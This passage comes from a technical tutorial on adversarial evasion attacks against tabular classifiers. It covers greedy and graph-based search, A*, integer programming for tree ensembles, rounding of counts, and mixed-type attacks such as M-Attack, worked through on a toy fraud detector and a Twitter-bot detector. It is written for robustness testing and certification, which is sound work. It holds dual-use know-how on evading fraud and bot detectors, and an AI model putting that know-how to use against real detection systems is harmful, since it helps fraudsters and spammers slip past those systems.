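Adding feature 3 helps the attacker more with the larger set, because the attacker can then switch feature 1 to its other value. The proof fails here because it equates a difference between two maxima with the maximum of the differences. The proof holds when each feature has only one replacement value, as a binary flag does.

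The softmax layer can also make the probabilities break submodularity, even in a linear model. In the fraud detector, a work address alone raises the probability of "honest" from 0.15 to 0.43, a gain of 0.27. With a desktop already in place, it raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.77, a larger gain of 0.32. Greedy search still finds the best record here because the probability and the score rank all records in the same order.

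Weak submodularity relaxes the condition. It uses a ratio γ, which is the smallest value of the sum of the features' separate gains divided by their joint gain. If γ is below 1, each round closes at least γ/k of the gap, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1. *Robust Maximization of Non-Submodular Objectives* (2018) cites a result that γ is at least m/L when the objective is strongly concave and smooth, where m and L are lower and upper limits on its curvature. Classifiers are rarely concave, and a ReLU network also has linear stretches with no curvature, so m is 0 and the result gives no guarantee. The FEAT paper extends the idea to non-concave classifiers, but its bound also depends on local curvature limits that a tester would have to find. The paper also notes that strict submodularity would require all of a network's parameters to be positive,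 which is unrealistic.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han et al., 2022) uses greedy search to assess robustness as well as to attack. It argues that although exact certification is NP-hard, greedy search can certify any measurable classifier that meets a mild smoothness condition. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the largest possible rise in the wrong class's output. If it raises that output by 0.2, no attack of the same size can raise it by more than 0.2 / (1 − e^(−γ)). For γ = 1 this limit is 0.32, which may be low enough to prove that the record is safe. For γ = 0.1 it is 2.1, which is useless because a probability can't rise by more than 1. The certificate therefore depends on a reliable value of γ, without which a failed greedy search doesn't rule out a successful attack of the same size.

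### Changes that only work together

Greedy search fails on the earlier detector with the score 1 + a + b − 4ab, which treats a desktop with a work address as a normal office purchase. Making both changes lowers the score from 1 to −1, but either change alone raises it to 2, so γ is 0. A search that accepts only improvements stops immediately, and stepwise greedy search does no better because there are no earlier changes to undo.

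An attacker could require the search to make the least harmful change in every round. With only these two features, this works because the first round changes one and the second round changes the other. But if the record also has 18 features with no effect on the score, the search will change those first and use up its budget.

Trying all pairs of changes is the most dependable remedy. For 20 features with ten values each, there are 190 × 81 = 15,390 pairs, compared with 180 single changes. The intrusion data would give about 231 million pairs, so the attacker would need a shortlist. Searching pairs also misses attacks that need three changes at once.

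A beam search finds the office purchase only if it keeps a record with one of the two changes after the first round. It is likely to do so when the first change does only slight harm. If that change is among the worst of the 180 single changes, as it may be here, the beam has to be almost 180 records wide, and the search takes about as much computation as trying all pairs.

Random restarts begin from a record with one random change and continue greedily from there. If only one pair of changes works, two of the 180 possible starts lead to it, so the attacker needs 90 restarts on average. Each restart takes 171 queries to score the next change, for an average total of 15,390, the same as trying every pair. Restarts therefore don't make a single working pair easier to find, but they save queries when many different combinations would succeed.

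Gradients can still help shortlist features if the attacker ignores their sign. HotFlip's estimate ranks the desktop and the work address last, because each appears to raise the score. Lei and colleagues' attack ranks features by the length of the gradient, so it can shortlist both and find the successful pair by scoring them jointly. A tester can instead rank features by the largest absolute value of HotFlip's estimate. This ranking also avoids the problem with constants added to a feature's columns. Trying all pairs among the top ten features, with ten values each, takes 45 × 81 = 3,645 queries.

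## Finding the cheapest change with a guarantee

A greedy search can find an attack, but it can't prove that the attack is the cheapest. The last search on the fraud detector found a $10 evasion that used a desktop and a work address, but its nine queries didn't rule out one for $6 or even $4. To state the lowest price of evading a classifier, a tester needs a search that rules out every cheaper record.

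### Records as nodes, changes as edges

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the attacker's options as a transformation graph. Each node is a valid record, and each edge is a single change the attacker can make, with its own cost. The cheapest attack is the path with the lowest total cost from the original record to any record that the classifier gets wrong.

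A tester rules out an impossible change by leaving its edge out of the graph. Edges have a direction, so a tester can let the attacker add purchases but not remove them. The graph doesn't depend on the classifier, so a tester can use the same one to compare several models. A search generates a record's neighbours only when it reaches that record, so it can work on a graph far too large to store.

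In the fraud detector example, each edge replaces the original device, replaces the original email address or adds one purchase. Edges between two replacement values could undercut the listed prices. If switching from "other" to an iPhone cost $1, the path through "other" would reach the iPhone for $2 instead of the listed $3.

### Uniform-cost search

Uniform-cost search keeps a queue of records that it has reached but not yet examined. It repeatedly removes the lowest-cost record and checks whether it evades the classifier. If it does, the search stops. Otherwise, the search adds that record's neighbours to the queue. Because records leave the queue in order of cost, every lower-cost record has already failed when the search finds the first one that succeeds.

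The table lists the fraud detector's records in that order. The last two columns belong to A*, the next algorithm.

| Cost so far | Changes | Score | Estimated remaining cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | 1.70 | $2.27 | $2.27 |
| $1 | other | 1.00 | $1.33 | $2.33 |
| $2 | desktop | 0.20 | $0.27 | $2.27 |
| $3 | iphone | 0.30 | $0.40 | $3.40 |
| $3 | one extra purchase | 1.55 | $2.07 | $5.07 |
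| $4 | other, one extra purchase | 0.85 | $1.13 | $5.13 |
| $5 | desktop, one extra purchase | 0.05 | $0.07 | $5.07 |
| $5 | paid | 0.60 | $0.80 | $5.80 |
| $6 | other, paid | −0.10 | $0 | $6.00 |

A record with an "other" device and a paid address evades the detector for $6. The eight records above it all fail, so no cheaper record evades it. Two other records also cost $6, and the search may examine them first, depending on how it breaks ties.

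Uniform-cost search can be slow because it ignores the score. It examines an extra purchase before a paid address because the purchase costs less, even though the purchase barely helps. With 20 features, nine alternatives for each and a price of $1 per change, the search would have to examine about 33 million cheaper records before reaching a $5 attack.

### A* and estimates that never exceed the true cost

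A* orders the queue by the cost so far plus a heuristic, which is an estimate of the remaining cost. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* also finds the cheapest attack. Suppose the cheapest attack costs c*. Until the search reaches it, the queue always contains some record on the cheapest path to it, and that record's sum is at most c*. A more expensive attack's sum is its own cost, which is above c*, so it can't leave the queue first.

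Kulynych and colleagues get an admissible estimate by ignoring the requirement that records be valid. Let r(x) be the length of the shortest move that takes x across the decision boundary, with fractions and impossible combinations allowed. If edge costs are distances under some norm, then for any successful record x*,

r(x) ≤ ‖x* − x‖ ≤ cost of any path from x to x*.

The first inequality holds because moving straight to x* crosses the boundary, so it can't be shorter than the shortest move that does. The second holds because a path of several steps is at least as long as the straight line between its ends. A robustness measure for continuous inputs therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of a discrete attack.

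For a linear model with score f(x) = w·x + b and a threshold of zero, there is an exact formula:

r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*.

The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest change in score that a move of length 1 can cause. If length is measured in L1, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. For L2 it is the L2 length of w, and for L-infinity it is the sum of the absolute weights. If the L1 length multiplies each column's change by a penalty, the dual norm is the largest ratio of a column's absolute weight to its penalty.

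In the fraud detector, the android and free columns have a price of zero, which would make that ratio infinite. To avoid this, the tester can rewrite the detector again by subtracting Android's contribution from all four devices and the free address's contribution from all three emails, then adding both to the constant. The android and free columns now have zero weight, so the tester can drop them. The desktop has the largest remaining ratio, 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 points per dollar. The original record therefore needs changes costing at least 1.7 / 0.75 = $2.27.

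A* saves little here because all eight cheaper records have a sum below $6, so it must examine them too and avoids only the ties. The estimate is weak because it is calculated as if the attacker could keep buying reductions at the desktop's rate. Using the simplices with the cost ball would give a tighter estimate of $2.91 for the original record, but would require more computation at every node.

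A* has to keep searching until a successful record comes out of the queue. A common mistake is to stop as soon as one is generated. Here, A* examines the desktop before "other", so it generates the $7 attack, a desktop with a paid address, before the $6 one. Stopping then would return the $7 attack.

Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a factor above 1, so the search concentrates on records that look close to success. The attack it finds costs at most that factor times the minimum. With a factor of 5, the search on the fraud detector examines four or five records instead of eight and returns the $7 attack, which is within the guaranteed limit of $30.

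A reimplementation that follows the paper's summary of the algorithms would order the queue by the cost of the last edge, but the guarantee requires the cost of the entire path. With the printed rule, uniform-cost search on the fraud detector would try every combination of devices and purchases before any change of email, and return an attack costing at least $8. The printed formula can also overestimate the remaining cost when an attack must reach a certain confidence. If the detector has to be 75% sure that a transaction is honest, the target score is −1.10, not 0. A record at −1.05 then needs a further change of only 0.05, but the formula would use 1.05.

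### Evading a Twitter-bot detector

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression that detects automated Twitter accounts. The data covered 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and the detector was 88% accurate, against a baseline of 65%. They divided each numeric feature, such as the number of replies or the age of the account, into 20 bins and one-hot encoded the bins. Each edge moves a feature up or down by one bin, or adds or removes one of six kinds of app used for posting. This changes two columns, so each edge covers an L1 distance of 2.

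They attacked the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to evade it, and 3.9 were enough to make it at least 75% confident that the account was human. Moving one feature by three bins counts as three changes.

The minimum cost in the graph was up to 26 times the continuous estimate r(x), and up to 486 times for the 75% attacks. The largest ratios probably come from accounts close to the boundary, because an account at an L1 distance of 0.08 still needs one whole change, which has a length of 2. The averages are much closer. An average of 2.2 changes gives a total length of 4.4, and the average estimate was 2.18. The continuous estimate therefore typically understated the attacker's effort by a factor of about two.

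A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search but was sometimes slower, which Kulynych and colleagues attribute to their Python code. Weighted A* with a factor of 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude. With every factor they tried, up to 10, it still found a minimum-cost attack for every account in the basic test, and its attacks in the 75% test cost at most 1.2 times the minimum. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best record at each step, did equally well without any guarantee, which could be checked only because the exact search had found the minimum costs.

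How much search A* saves depends on the norm. Within each norm, all edges have the same cost, so L1, L2 and L-infinity lead to the same cheapest attacks. But the average estimate was 2.18 under L1, where an edge costs 2, 0.52 under L2, where it costs 1.41, and 0.059 under L-infinity, where it costs 1. When the estimate is a small fraction of an edge's cost, A* has to examine nearly all records at one cost before moving on to the next, much as uniform-cost search does.

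A tester can also strengthen the L1 estimate by adding a constant to every column of a feature, as in the rewritten detector, because this can lower the largest absolute weight. Suppose every change of device or email in the fraud detector counts equally and the purchases stay at two. The largest weight is 1.0, so the attacker must move an L1 distance of at least 1.7, or 0.85 changes. Shifting the device contributions to run from −0.75 to 0.75, and the email contributions from −0.7 to 0.7, raises the estimate to 1.7 / 0.75 = 2.27, or 1.13 changes, which proves that one change is never enough.

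The formula for r(x) is exact only for linear models. For a support vector machine with a curved boundary, Kulynych and colleagues replaced w with the gradient at the current record. This estimate can be too high, so the search is no longer guaranteed to find a cheapest attack. Every attack it found in the test was still a cheapest one. Computing the gradients took so long that A* was faster than uniform-cost search only with a factor above 2.

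The guarantee also applies only to the graph, and this graph appears to contain impossible accounts. The detector's inputs include the total number of apps an account has used. The paper's examples change the list of apps but never this total, even when an account goes from three kinds of app to two. Unless both totals fall into the same bin, no real account could produce such a record. The true minimum cost may be higher than the reported one if a graph contains impossible records, or lower if it omits changes the attacker can make.

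In a final run, Kulynych and colleagues assumed that an attacker pays about $2 for a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet, and can add these actions but not remove them. An attack existed for 70% of the accounts, and the cheapest one cost $35.70 on average and $281.60 at most. A 75% attack existed for only 19% of the accounts. Since uniform-cost search is exhaustive, the remaining accounts are provably safe from this attacker, whatever the budget.

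The cheapest attack is not necessarily the best one to use against an unknown model. Attacks that only just crossed the logistic regression's boundary fooled four other models 38% to 74% of the time, while those that reached 75% confidence fooled them 84% to 100% of the time.

### Universal Greedy: the most effect per dollar

Exact search can take a very large number of queries, and the estimate for A* requires the model's weights. In their paper on cost and utility, Kireev and colleagues keep the graph but give up the guarantee. Their attack, Universal Greedy, moves at each step to the neighbour with the highest value of

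(rise in the output for the wrong class) / (cost of the change).

It keeps only one record at a time, a beam size of 1, and like plain greedy search it needs only the model's outputs.

In the fraud detector, the drop in score per dollar plays the same role. It is 0.75 for a desktop, 0.70 for "other", 0.47 for an iPhone, 0.22 for a paid address, 0.175 for a work address and 0.05 for a purchase. The attack picks the desktop and then the paid address, for a total of $7. Greedy search without prices spends $10, and the minimum is $6. The attack misses the minimum because the desktop has the largest drop per dollar, but the attacker doesn't need all of that drop once they have a paid address. Trying cheaper values for each change, as in the repair rule for rounding, would find the $6 attack.

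A tight budget causes a bigger problem. With $6, the attacker who has bought a desktop can't afford a paid address, and an extra purchase leaves the score at 0.05. A version that stops when no affordable change improves the score would report that no attack exists. The printed algorithm continues as long as there is an affordable neighbour it hasn't visited, even a worse one, so it may still find the $6 attack.

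Kireev and colleagues tried larger beams on the card transactions in IEEECIS. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet.

| Beam size | $10 budget | $30 budget | No budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3 | 56.6 | 68.2 |
| 10 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| 100 | 45.3 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

They conclude that the beam size makes no difference, which is true of the first two columns. The 68.2% is hard to explain. The attacker in this test can change only three features: the device type ($0.10), the email domain ($0.20) and the card type ($20). Changing all three costs $20.30, which is already within a $30 budget, so removing the limit shouldn't help. The figure may come from a different set of records.

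The small number of changeable features also explains why wider beams didn't help. An attack on these data involves at most three changes, so a greedy search has few chances to make a bad choice. The beam comparison didn't include the third dataset, home loans, where the attacker can change 28 features.

Universal Greedy is the graph search from the section on relaxation that outperformed PGD using only TabNet's outputs, even though PGD had access to the model's gradients.

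Kireev and colleagues also compared the attack's costs with the true minimum from uniform-cost search. The median ratio was 1, so at least half of the attacks were as cheap as possible or nearly so. The mean was 1.8 across all models and 1.03 on TabNet, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. The prices suggest how this happens. Suppose changing only the email domain would evade the model for $0.20, but the attack changes the device first because that looks better per dollar. If the email change then no longer works, the attacker has to buy a new card, which brings the total to $20.10, or 100.5 times the minimum. A tester who reports average attack costs from a greedy search should therefore check the most expensive cases with an exact search.

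### Tree ensembles as an integer program

Decision trees have no useful gradient, but their structure allows a different kind of exact search. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose software can then solve it. For the fraud detector's sign convention, the program has these parts:

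- Each distinct split gets a variable p, which is 1 if its condition holds, such as "purchases < 5", and 0 otherwise.
- Splits on the same feature must agree. Fewer than three purchases also means fewer than five, so p₃ ≤ p₅.
- Each leaf gets a variable l. The leaf variables of a tree sum to 1. At the root, those on the "yes" side sum to p and those on the "no" side to 1 − p. At lower splits, these sums can't exceed p and 1 − p.
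- The sum of all leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf variable, must be below zero.
- The objective is the total cost, written as a weighted sum of the p variables.

One-hot columns need one more constraint. A tree tests a column with a condition such as "desktop < 0.5", which holds when the device is not a desktop. If a feature has K columns, the constraint is

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1.

Exactly one condition then fails, so exactly one column holds a 1 and the group sums to 1.

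Leaving this constraint out brings back the transaction with two devices. Suppose a detector has two small trees. The first adds −0.5 for an iPhone and 0.6 for anything else, and the second does the same for a desktop. The total is

1.1 × (p_iphone + p_desktop) − 1.

An Android phone or "other" device scores 1.2, and an iPhone or a desktop scores 0.1, so the detector flags all four. Without the constraint, the solver sets both variables to 0 and reports an attack with a score of −1. With the constraint, at most one of them can be 0, so the score can't fall below 0.1 and the solver reports that the program has no solution. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that this result proves that no adversarial example exists.

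The constraint has to cover every category, including those the trees never test. These two trees have no splits on "other" or Android. If the tester created variables only for the splits in the model, the constraint would force the device to be an iPhone or a desktop, which could rule out cheaper attacks or even the original record.

The device's part of the objective is 3(1 − p_iphone) + 2(1 − p_desktop) + 1(1 − p_other), with coefficients from the first row of the cost matrix. The formulation can also handle libraries such as LightGBM that split on a set of categories, because "the device is in this set" can be written as a sum of the same variables.

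Solvers typically use branch and bound. They first relax the problem by allowing fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the cost. They then pick a variable with a fractional value, consider the cases where it is 0 and where it is 1 separately, and discard any case whose lower bound exceeds the cost of the best attack found so far. The search ends when no cases are left to examine.

No known exact method is fast in every case. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that merely deciding whether any record crosses the boundary of a tree ensemble is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part clauses. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and a large negative number if it is false. The total is positive only when every clause is true, so finding a record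 with a positive score solves the 3-SAT problem. The construction uses only yes-or-no features, so the problem stays hard even if the attacker can make only discrete changes.

### Where exact search stops being practical

When the attacker can change only a few features, a tester can score every combination of those features' values, so the size of the model matters less. The result is exact for any model, including neural networks.

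With more features, optimal attacks are easiest to find for linear models, followed by trees. Kantchelian and colleagues computed optimal attacks on 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 that distinguished handwritten digits. They then trained a hardened ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6 on attacked images. After a day on a six-core machine, the solver was still computing one attack against this ensemble. They instead reported the best attack found within an hour, which gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model.

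In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) ran the same program with the open-source solver SCIP on six datasets, including IEEECIS. Checking took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. The time grew exponentially or nearly exponentially with both tree depth and the number of trees. Boosted trees were about ten times faster to check than random forests. Using a tenth of the trees in a forest made checking 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

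These times are only a rough guide for categorical attacks. Gerlach and colleagues converted categories to ordinal codes and limited how much any feature could change. On IEEECIS the limit was about 0.00015, far too small to change a category such as device type. Attacks within that limit still reduced the accuracy of an ordinary random forest from 77% to 10%, so almost all of the drop must have come from tiny changes to numeric values near a split.

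Other kinds of solver now outperform integer programming in many cases. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) compared four approaches on ten datasets. They sought the smallest change that would reverse a decision in order to explain it, which is the same problem as finding the cheapest attack. Constraint programming was the best overall. It represents each numeric feature by the interval between splits that contains its value, and has a built-in rule that exactly one column of a one-hot group is 1. Maximum satisfiability solvers, which work with true-or-false statements, did especially well on forests whose trees each cast one vote. Integer programming remained competitive when the features had a moderate number of split levels and the tester could reuse one program for many records. Khouna and colleagues also cite earlier results in which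 faster heuristics returned changes more than ten times larger than necessary. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) ranks the solvers in the same way.

A tester who has to attack thousands of records can save time by learning from the first few. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that attacks on one ensemble keep changing the same features. In two datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks. Their method fixes the rarely changed features and removes the branches that this makes unreachable. Any attack on the smaller ensemble also works on the full one. If the method finds no attack on the smaller ensemble, one may still exist on the full ensemble, so it falls back on the full search. The method made attacks 7.7 times faster on average.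 When a cost matrix shows which features the attacker can't change, a tester can fix those features and prune in the same way without missing any attacks.

Neural networks are even harder. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes an exact verifier for networks when an attacker can change only a few inputs. It still relies on the integer programming solver Gurobi for subproblems it can't split further. In a test on the smallest network with a limit of three changed inputs, replacing Gurobi with a specialised neural network verifier made it ten times slower. On one-hot data, a limit of three allows only one change of category, since each change alters two inputs.

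An exact search can produce useful limits even if it doesn't finish. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduces Veritas, a search designed for this purpose. It runs A* over the trees, choosing one leaf per tree and rejecting leaves whose conditions contradict each other. For an attacker who wants a low score, it estimates what the remaining trees will add by summing their lowest compatible leaves. This estimate is never higher than the true amount, so the lowest total in the queue is always a limit that no record can score below. If that limit is above zero, the record is safe, even before the search finishes. Veritas can also enforce the rule that each one-hot group contains a single 1. With 30 seconds per problem, it found the exact optimum three to five times as often as the best earlier method.

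A tester can report an unfinished search for the cheapest attack in the same way. If the solver has found an attack for $7 and ruled out everything below $4, the cheapest attack costs between $4 and $7.

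## Integers, ordered levels and records of mixed type

A graph search adds purchases one at a time, so it only scores whole numbers. A gradient attack treats a count, an age or a grade as a real number, then has to convert the result to a permitted value. This step affects many features. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2024) tests its attack on three datasets in which 14 of the 18 non-categorical features hold whole numbers.

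### From a real number back to a count

The conversion takes five steps:

1. Optimise the count as a real number, in the scaled units that the model uses.
2. Undo the scaling.
3. Round to a whole number.
4. Clip to the permitted range, whose ends must also be whole numbers.
5. Scale the result again and score the record.

Suppose the fraud detector's training transactions average six past purchases, with a standard deviation of five. Two purchases then standardise to (2 − 6) / 5 = −0.8. The attacker has already switched to a desktop, which leaves a score of 0.2. Each extra purchase lowers the score by 0.15, so the attacker needs 0.2 / 0.15 = 1.33 more to reach zero, or 3.33 in total. That standardises to (3.33 − 6) / 5 = −0.53.

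Rounding 3.33 to the nearest whole number gives three purchases and a score of 0.05, so the detector still flags the transaction. With four purchases, the score is −0.10 and the transaction evades the detector. A tester who scored only the rounded record would report a failure, even though one more purchase would have made the attack succeed. Rounding before undoing the scaling is worse, because it turns −0.53 into −1, which corresponds to one purchase and a score of 0.35.

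For a linear model, a safety margin prevents the first error. Rounding to the nearest whole number moves a count by at most half a unit, so it can raise this score by at most 0.075. With a target score of −0.075 instead of 0, the attack ends at 3.83 purchases, which rounds to four. With several counts, the margin is half the sum of their absolute weights. A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, so the tester has to score the rounded record and, if that record fails, try nearby ones.

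### Rounding after every step

Some attacks round after each gradient step so that the model scores only whole numbers. This can prevent the attack from changing a feature at all. If a purchase count has a standard deviation of 5, a step of 0.05 standard deviations changes it by 0.25. A count of 2 becomes 2.25 and is rounded back to 2, so taking more steps of that size doesn't help.

Each step has to be longer than half a purchase, or 0.1 standard deviations, to change the rounded count. A step of exactly half a purchase is unreliable because Python rounds ties to the nearest even number. It rounds 2.5 to 2 but 3.5 to 4, so an attack that starts from two purchases stays there.

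A better solution is to keep an unrounded copy of the count. The gradient steps update the copy, and the attack rounds it only to score the record. With steps of a quarter of a purchase, the copy reaches 3.5 after six steps. This rounds to four purchases, and the record evades the detector.

TabPGD, the gradient attack inside CaFA, moves each numeric feature by a fixed share of its range and converts integer features back to whole numbers after every step. In the experiments, each step was 1/3,000 of the range, and the total change could not exceed 1/30 of it. If past purchases run from 0 to 20, one step is 0.0067 purchases. The paper's text describes rounding to the closest integer, which would erase every such step for any feature with a range below 1,500. The printed pseudocode has a ceiling sign, so it rounds up instead. An upward step would then add a whole purchase, while a downward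 step would have no effect.

The pseudocode also clips to the budget after rounding. The budget allows a change of 20/30 = 0.67 purchases, so clipping would turn three purchases into 2.67. To keep the feature an integer, the limits must also be whole numbers, which here leaves only the original value of two. The released code may handle both points differently, so anyone using it should check whether the integer features change.

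For each categorical feature, TabPGD sums the gradient for each one-hot column over all the steps so far and picks the category with the largest total. Many small gradients in the same direction can therefore add up to a change of category.

### Which way to round

The table compares rounding rules for the attacker who has a desktop and whose attack ends at 3.33 purchases. The first row uses steps of 0.25 purchases.

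| Rule | Purchases | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, after every step | 2 | 0.20 | $2 |
| Nearest, at the end | 3 | 0.05 | $5 |
| Towards the original value | 3 | 0.05 | $5 |
| Away from the original value | 4 | −0.10 | $8 |
| Try both neighbours | 3, then 4 | 0.05, then −0.10 | $8 |

Rounding towards the original value can't push a count outside its range or make the perturbation larger. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule to keep features within their bounds. But it shrinks every change, so an attack that stops just past the decision boundary will often fail after rounding.

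Rounding away from the original value keeps the full change but can overshoot. An attack that ends at 4.02 purchases would be rounded to five, wasting $3. Rounding this way can also exceed the budget. With $7 and the original email address, the unrounded attack appears affordable at $2 + 1.33 × $3 = $6. An attack with three purchases fails, and one with four costs $8, so no real attack of this kind fits the budget.

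The direction of rounding also matters when features depend on each other. In the loan data that Simonetto and colleagues used, the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. Suppose an attack raises open accounts from 6 to 7.3 and lowers total accounts from 9 to 7.6. Rounding away from the original values gives 8 open accounts and 7 total accounts, which breaks the rule. Rounding both to the nearest whole number, or both towards their original values, always preserves this kind of rule. No rounding method reliably preserves a sum. For example, rounding each number in 2.4 + 3.4 = 5.8 to the nearest whole number gives 2 + 3 = 6, so the tester should round the parts first and then recompute the total.

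Trying both neighbouring integers for each count is the safest choice when few counts have changed. Since m counts give 2^m combinations, a tester can adapt prioritised rounding for longer records. The tester first rounds every count towards its original value, then moves counts one at a time to the other neighbour, starting with the change that lowers the score most per dollar.

### Ordered grades

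A grade such as an education level or a credit rating has an order but no natural distance between levels. Coding the levels as 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes them evenly spaced. A gradient attack on those codes is reasonable if the model receives the grade as one number and its score changes steadily from level to level. If the attack measures its budget by distance, moving the grade more levels should also be harder for the attacker.

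A neural network can easily break the second condition. Suppose a customer's membership level is the only feature the attacker can change, and levels 1 to 4 score 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2. A gradient step from level 1 goes down, towards a level that doesn't exist, so the attack stays at level 1. Scoring all four levels finds the evasion at level 4. Few ordered features have more than a dozen levels, so a tester can usually score them all and use the order only to set how hard each change is for the attacker.

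If the model receives one-hot columns, the grade is a categorical feature for the attack, and a cost matrix can express the order of its levels. A model designer can instead use one column per threshold ("at least level 2", "at least level 3" and "at least level 4"), so that level 3 becomes (1, 1, 0). Moving by k levels changes k columns and has L1 length k, whereas any change of level in one-hot columns has length 2. This encoding also has invalid vectors, such as (0, 1, 0), which would mean at least level 3 but below level 2.

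### What binning loses

Binning turns a number into an ordered level, so an attack on a binned feature returns only a bin, and the tester must then choose a value inside it. The cheapest value is normally the edge nearest the original. With the earlier bins of 0–4 and 5–9, the attacker needs three more purchases to reach the second bin, which cost $9. Reaching the middle of that bin, a total of seven purchases, would cost $15.

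One-hot bins also lose the order, which a cost matrix has to restore.

A different error arises when the attack uses bins but the model doesn't. Suppose a search considers only 2, 7 or 12 purchases. For an attacker with a desktop and the original email address, it finds an evasion at seven purchases for $17 but misses the one at four purchases for $8. Even a search that finds the cheapest evasion on its own grid can therefore overestimate the true minimum cost by more than a factor of two.

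### Why attacking numbers and categories in sequence can fail

Many records combine categories with numbers. An obvious approach is to run a numeric attack such as PGD and then a greedy search over the categories, or to run them in the reverse order. On the fraud detector, the order makes no difference if each group has its own budget, because the score is a sum of separate contributions. The order can matter when the effect of a number depends on a category.

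In this example, a detector gives the following scores, and an attacker can change the device and add up to two purchases. The score changes evenly with each purchase.

| Device | No extra purchases | Two extra purchases |
|---|---|---|
| android (original) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| iphone | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| desktop | 0.35 | −0.05 |

An attacker who chooses the numbers first adds no purchases, because extra purchases raise the score on an Android phone. Switching to the iPhone then gives the lowest score, 0.25. An attacker who chooses the device first also picks the iPhone, then adds two purchases and reaches 0.15. Both attacks fail, and neither finds the combination of the desktop and two extra purchases.

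Repeating the two stages until neither helps would fix this. Once the record has an iPhone and two extra purchases, searching the devices again finds the desktop. However, repetition can't find a pair of changes that are each harmful alone, such as the desktop and work address in the section on greedy search.

### M-Attack: changing both at once

M-Attack, from *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), moves the numbers and the categories in the same loop. It handles categories as PCAA does, by optimising probabilities and drawing records from them. The attack maximises the expected loss under three limits:

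- the total absolute change in the numeric features is at most ε₁,
- at most ε₂ categorical features change,
- the distance D from the original record, which takes correlations into account, is at most ε₃.

In practice, penalties in the objective stand in for the second and third limits. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the original numbers and put all the probability on the original categories.
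2. Compute the gradient of the objective for the numbers and the probabilities.
3. Move the numbers by a step of fixed L1 length in the direction that helps most. This puts the whole step into the feature with the largest gradient.
4. Move the probabilities along their gradient.
5. Project the numbers back within ε₁ and return the probabilities to their permitted range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then draw several sets of categories and keep the one with the highest objective.

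If the attack uses Gumbel-softmax samples, as the paper suggests, the probabilities need a floor just above zero, as in PCAA.

The algorithm doesn't round counts. Its output can therefore contain 3.33 purchases, and the tester has to apply the rounding and rescoring steps separately.

The distance D is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how features normally vary together. It is defined as D = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ, where δ is the change and Σ is the covariance matrix of the numeric and one-hot columns. It is meant to discourage combinations such as an 18-year-old parent, an example Xu and colleagues take from loan applications.

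A two-column example shows why this distance favours a joint search. Suppose half of all customers have a work address, and having one correlates at 0.6 with the number of past purchases. Switching a customer to a work address changes the address column by two standard deviations, which gives D = 2² / (1 − 0.6²) = 6.25. If the attacker also adds six purchases, or 1.2 standard deviations, D falls to 4. The larger change looks more ordinary because customers with work addresses usually buy more.

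The covariance matrix has no inverse because the one-hot columns of each feature always sum to 1. M-Attack therefore keeps only the m directions in which the data vary most. Unfortunately, this removes the penalty for moving in directions where real records hardly vary. For example, if total debt always equals mortgage debt plus card debt, breaking that rule means moving in a direction with no variance, and D ignores that part of the change.

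Xu and colleagues tested M-Attack against a small neural network on card transactions (108 numeric and 32 categorical features), home loans (73 and 28) and online advertisements (13 and 7). They compared M-Attack with two sequential attacks, which ran PGD on the numeric features and then either a greedy or an exhaustive search over the most influential categorical features. An attack succeeded if the network misclassified the record and a density estimate didn't flag it as abnormal. The threshold used would also flag a tenth of unchanged records.

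M-Attack had the highest success rate on the card and advertising data, while all the attacks did well on the home loan data. M-Attack also reached the highest average loss among attacks with a similar distance D, and its lead was larger when D was small. This fits the two-column example, since a sequential attack can't choose a category and a number together. The greedy version was the fastest, but M-Attack's running time doesn't grow with the number of categories it may change.

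These results support attacking both groups together but don't show that M-Attack's gradients are necessary. Both baselines made a single pass, and reversing the order gave similar results. A baseline that alternated between numbers and categories would have been a fairer test. M-Attack also picks the best of several draws at the end. The experiments excluded categorical features with more than 50 values, where search is slowest and M-Attack's speed advantage should be greatest.

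### Sharing one budget

M-Attack sets a separate limit for each kind of change, so there is no need to compare a new device with an extra purchase. But a tester must report a success rate for each pair of limits, and an attacker who stays well under one limit can't exceed the other in exchange.

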